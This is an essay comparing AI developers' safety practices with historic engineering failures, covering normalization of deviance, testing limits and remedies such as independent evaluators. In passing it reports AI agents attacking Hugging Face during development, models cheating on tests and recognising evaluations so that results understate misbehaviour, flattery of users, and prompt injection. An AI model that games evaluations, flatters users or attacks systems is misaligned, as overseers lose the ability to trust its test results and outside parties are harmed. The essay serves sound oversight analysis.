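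The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch Challenger and described a process she called the normalization of deviance. An organisation breaks one of its own safety norms, nothing bad happens, and it gradually comes to treat the violation as normal. At NASA, each shuttle that returned safely with eroded seals made the erosion look more acceptable. Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the procedures and sincerely thought the launch was safe, and she rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

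In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues argued that AI developers are predisposed to drift in the same way. Willison (2025) had already applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model reads. Willison worried that people would ignore this weakness until it caused real economic harm.

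Barkett and colleagues compare Challenger with the 737 MAX and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They identify four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. If they are right, adding safety procedures will not help much by itself, because an organisation can drift while completing every procedure.

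### How well the four mechanisms fit

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Eventually the people who urge caution have to prove that a system is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe. The best evidence of this at an AI developer is that OpenAI's executives reportedly said tests had to move quickly to keep releases on time. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have added safeguards when they could not rule out a danger, so Barkett and colleagues overstate the case when they claim that the burden of proof in AI has shifted just as it did at NASA.

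Barkett and colleagues attribute the pressure mainly to competition between companies and between the United States and China. But a programme can be under schedule pressure without a rival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses Challenger as an example of a disaster without competitive pressure, because the space race had largely faded by 1986. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) describes intense schedule pressure from Congress and the White House, and programme managers whose superiors judged them on how often they launched. These accounts can both be largely right if schedule pressure does harm whatever its source, as it did at Phoenix, which had no competitor. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would therefore remove one source of pressure but leave others, such as investors and internal targets.

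Competition does not always prevent a pause. The forum post *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* describes how NASA halted the programme after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, even though it was racing the Soviet Union to the moon. But both that halt and the broad pauses in AI training came only after incidents.

The second mechanism, false assurance from prior success, is a statistical mistake. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only failure rates above about 12% per flight. AI developers have even less reason to rely on a good record, because a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

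Staff dismissed warnings in some of the AI cases. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026, and Anthropic's reviewers treated correct warnings as false alarms. Each case resembles a single decision to fly the Space Shuttle with eroded seals. Normalization would be a series of such decisions, each made easier by the one before, and the published accounts do not clearly show one. The F-35 is a closer match to normalization. The services accepted aircraft without combat functions in 2024 and without radars in 2026, though they knew what was missing.

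Structural secrecy fits the AI cases best. The term means that the division of work keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, so nobody analysed them systematically. OpenAI's leaders restarted the July tests without knowing what another team had seen in May. Barkett and colleagues also cite safety researchers who left AI companies and criticised them publicly. This evidence is weaker because researchers who leave may not be typical of those who stay.

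Barkett and colleagues think the fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is perhaps the most advanced in AI. "Erosion" describes AI less well than it describes the FAA, which came to trust Boeing over decades of working together, because AI developers never had a strict regulator to begin with and outside oversight has grown since 2025. AI developers do resemble Boeing in that they mostly write their own safety rules, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. The expertise needed to check them also builds up inside the companies, so outsiders may fall further behind each year.

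### What a study of disasters can show

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the mechanisms in every industry it covered, including aviation, rail and healthcare. They take this as evidence that the mechanisms are general. It also makes the mechanisms less useful for predicting a catastrophe, because many organisations have them and never have a catastrophe. Suppose 100 organisations run dangerous technology, 90 of them show all four mechanisms, and three of those 90 have a disaster. A study of the three disasters would find the mechanisms every time, although 87 other organisations had the same mechanisms and no disaster.

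Hendrycks and colleagues describe organisations that run nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control with very few serious accidents. These organisations study near misses closely and encourage staff to report mistakes. The seven cases in the tables have the same weakness as the three disasters, since most became well documented because something went wrong. A better study would compare the failures with organisations that have few accidents.

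Barkett and colleagues also concede that a company which rewrites its safety framework may be learning rather than drifting. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether the changes follow new information about safety, which would indicate learning, or follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive, which would indicate drift.

Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's clause about rivals also fits a pattern of drift. But OpenAI's stricter monitoring followed an attack, which fits a pattern of learning. There have been too few changes so far to tell which pattern better describes these developers.

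### Withdrawing a model and repairing an aircraft

A developer can replace a hosted model within hours, faster than any of the four older programmes could correct a fault. That speed is a good reason to accept less testing when the likely faults are mild.

A developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief steals them, because nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues add that automated systems can fail quickly, and that developers may hesitate to withdraw a model because of the cost, the embarrassment or the risk of lawsuits.

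Someone also has to notice the fault, and OpenAI did not discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face until about a week later.

Weapons programmes get a financial warning when they build systems before verifying them, because each faulty unit adds to the cost of repairs. Repair bills for early F-35s, for example, were one reason the Pentagon bought fewer aircraft in a later batch. Developers of hosted AI models get no such warning, because replacing a faulty model is cheap and costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or 500 million.

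The harm still grows with the number of users, but it mostly falls on people other than the developers, and nobody adds it up. Courts could in principle make developers pay for it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability easily. The retrofit bill was a weak check even on the F-35, though, since the Pentagon kept buying aircraft for years after the first bills arrived.

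### Abilities that nobody specified

Aircraft designers start with requirements and try to meet them, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a model's performance on a particular task can jump without warning as developers train it with more resources. Testers therefore often have no agreed requirement to verify, or have one written without the new ability in mind.

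Safety frameworks fill part of this gap, but many of their requirements concern what a model must not do, unlike a requirement that a radar detect an object. For example, a model must either be unable to help someone build a weapon or have safeguards that prevent it from doing so. If a tester fails to get such help, the model may be safe, or the tester may not have tried hard enough.

Computer security has a similar problem. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that no general test can certify a system as secure enough for every purpose. Security engineers instead write a threat model, which lists the attacks a system should resist, the conditions under which it should resist them, and the attacks that are out of scope. Hall and colleagues found that AI researchers had made more progress in defining what their systems guarantee than what they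 do not. A complete list of exclusions would help customers decide where not to use a model.

Computer security practitioners once rushed out designs after too little scrutiny, and some failed badly. Over time, the field came to distrust systems that had not been tested at length, even though testing delayed products. This history is somewhat encouraging for AI, but the change took decades and many failures, and AI developers may not have as long.

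### Learning from users

Large-scale use reveals faults that testers are unlikely to find. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million conversations. A tester who runs 30,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure. If the developer offers the model to 1% of 500 million weekly users, and each has one conversation, about five failures will occur in the first week.

This supports gradual release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first and adds more users as it fixes faults. The method works only if someone recognises the failures, and the users who liked being flattered did not report flattery as a fault. It also works better when outsiders are free to look for weaknesses. Hall and colleagues report that many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage such research. Their own field went through a similar period, when companies often threatened researchers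 who reported flaws.

Gradual release is a poor way to find faults that can cause irreversible harm. A few bad answers about a recipe do little damage before the developer finds the fault, but if even one answer helps somebody start a pandemic, the developer finds it too late. The developer needs evidence about such dangers before the first outside user gets access or, for a model that might act on its own, before staff start to rely on it.

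### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an interceptor, an AI model may behave differently when engineers are watching. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when someone is evaluating them. When a model detects a test, testers have to work out how it would behave if it had not detected one.

Test results can understate how often a model misbehaves if it can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, it has about a 37% chance of showing no misbehaviour. The tester would then conclude from the 3/n rule that the failure rate was below 0.3%, less than a third of the true figure. If the model recognised every test, testing would never reveal the problem.

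People can distort tests too. For example, a test pilot who expects a fault may react faster than an airline crew. Engineers can allow for this because they understand roughly how human attention works, but they know much less about what an AI model has recognised.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons for not relying on tests of the final version. The other two are that some serious risks arise during internal use, long before release, and that safety depends partly on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. It hopes to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports its point because it happened during development, before any test of a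 finished product could have prevented it.

### Many customers and several rivals

The Pentagon could refuse F-35s or withhold money for those that were unfit for combat. Most AI customers can switch to another model, but they cannot inspect the developer's tests or hold back part of the price until the developer fixes a fault.

Developers also lose more by delaying when they have rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing does not show that OpenAI hurried, and two months may have been long enough to fix the model, but outsiders could not easily tell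 because OpenAI decides for itself when a model is ready.

Of the older programmes, the 737 MAX had the market most like that of frontier AI developers, since Boeing had a strong rival and many customers. Those customers did not always push for more safety. Southwest's contract, for example, gave Boeing a reason to avoid requiring simulator training for pilots.

A single government buyer does not guarantee that a system is ready before it is fielded, as the F-35s without radars show. Large AI customers could still adopt the Pentagon practice of requiring test results in their contracts and paying less when a developer does not deliver them.

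### Matching remedies to mechanisms

The cases suggest five remedies, each aimed at a different weakness.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Supporting case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers with power to delay | Schedule pressure and weak oversight | After talks with DOT&E staff, the Missile Defense Agency agreed to require two intercepts before producing its next interceptor | Later releases and wider access to secrets |
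| Dates tied to evidence | Schedule pressure | The agency delayed full production of the SM-3 Block IB until it had finished extra tests | Customers and staff cannot plan around a fixed date |
| Limits on early use | Concurrency | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Lost sales, and fewer users to find faults |
| Outside approval of changed requirements | Requirement relaxation | Phoenix's executives cut functions without telling the Treasury Board that its promised savings depended on them | Bad rules take longer to correct |
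| Protected channels for warnings | Structural secrecy | OpenAI restarted its July tests without the warnings from May | Time spent on false alarms |

Outside testers have gained more access at Anthropic and OpenAI, but both companies still decide when to release a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic.

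The terms of this access matter as much as its extent. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with now choose what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it removes only confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts. Companies have secrets to protect, but the public may need the same facts to judge a risk.

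Financial ties can also compromise testers. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that testers should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Barkett and colleagues go further and recommend that testers get their funding from sources other than the developer and have access that does not depend on the developer's cooperation.

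Congress is considering a bill that would give testers real authority. The American AI Security Act would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. A 60-day review would take up most of the ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. However, developers could work on the next model during the review, so releases would come later but not necessarily less often. The bill limits the delay by letting a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline, but an understaffed agency might then approve models by default.

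Anthropic's own draft bill sets a much higher bar for government action. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. This would protect developers from arbitrary delays, but the department might struggle to prove such a risk before any harm occurred. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government is likely to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

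Tying dates to evidence requires someone to say in advance what evidence would be enough. Safety cases are an established way to do this, and Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Barkett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of staged release that can look the same from outside. In the first, the model moves to the next stage unless someone shows that it is dangerous. In the second, it advances only after someone shows that it is safe, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to move quickly.

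OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow releases. But it also says that decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its safety advisers and overseen by a board committee, so even internal review appears to be optional.

Limits on early use should also cover models that a company is still training. OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. For released models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts that warn business customers that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. This would give customers a reason to keep the kind of fallback that Phoenix's users lacked.

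Outside approval matters most when a rule is unclear. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said certain safeguards applied only to models that could work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two critics thought the wording was clear, and no independent body existed to decide before release.

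The 737 MAX is a better precedent because Congress openly relaxed the rule on cockpit alerts and required a safety retrofit in return. But an outside body can be slow or wrong. If Anthropic was right that its self-copying threshold was too low, waiting for approval to change it would have diverted staff from more serious dangers.

Protected channels for warnings are the cheapest remedy. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies answer safety objections in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain responsible for the release date. They also recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reports, as in American aviation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check both whether a company has the right policies and whether it actively looks for hidden weaknesses.

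Such channels work only if staff trust them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.
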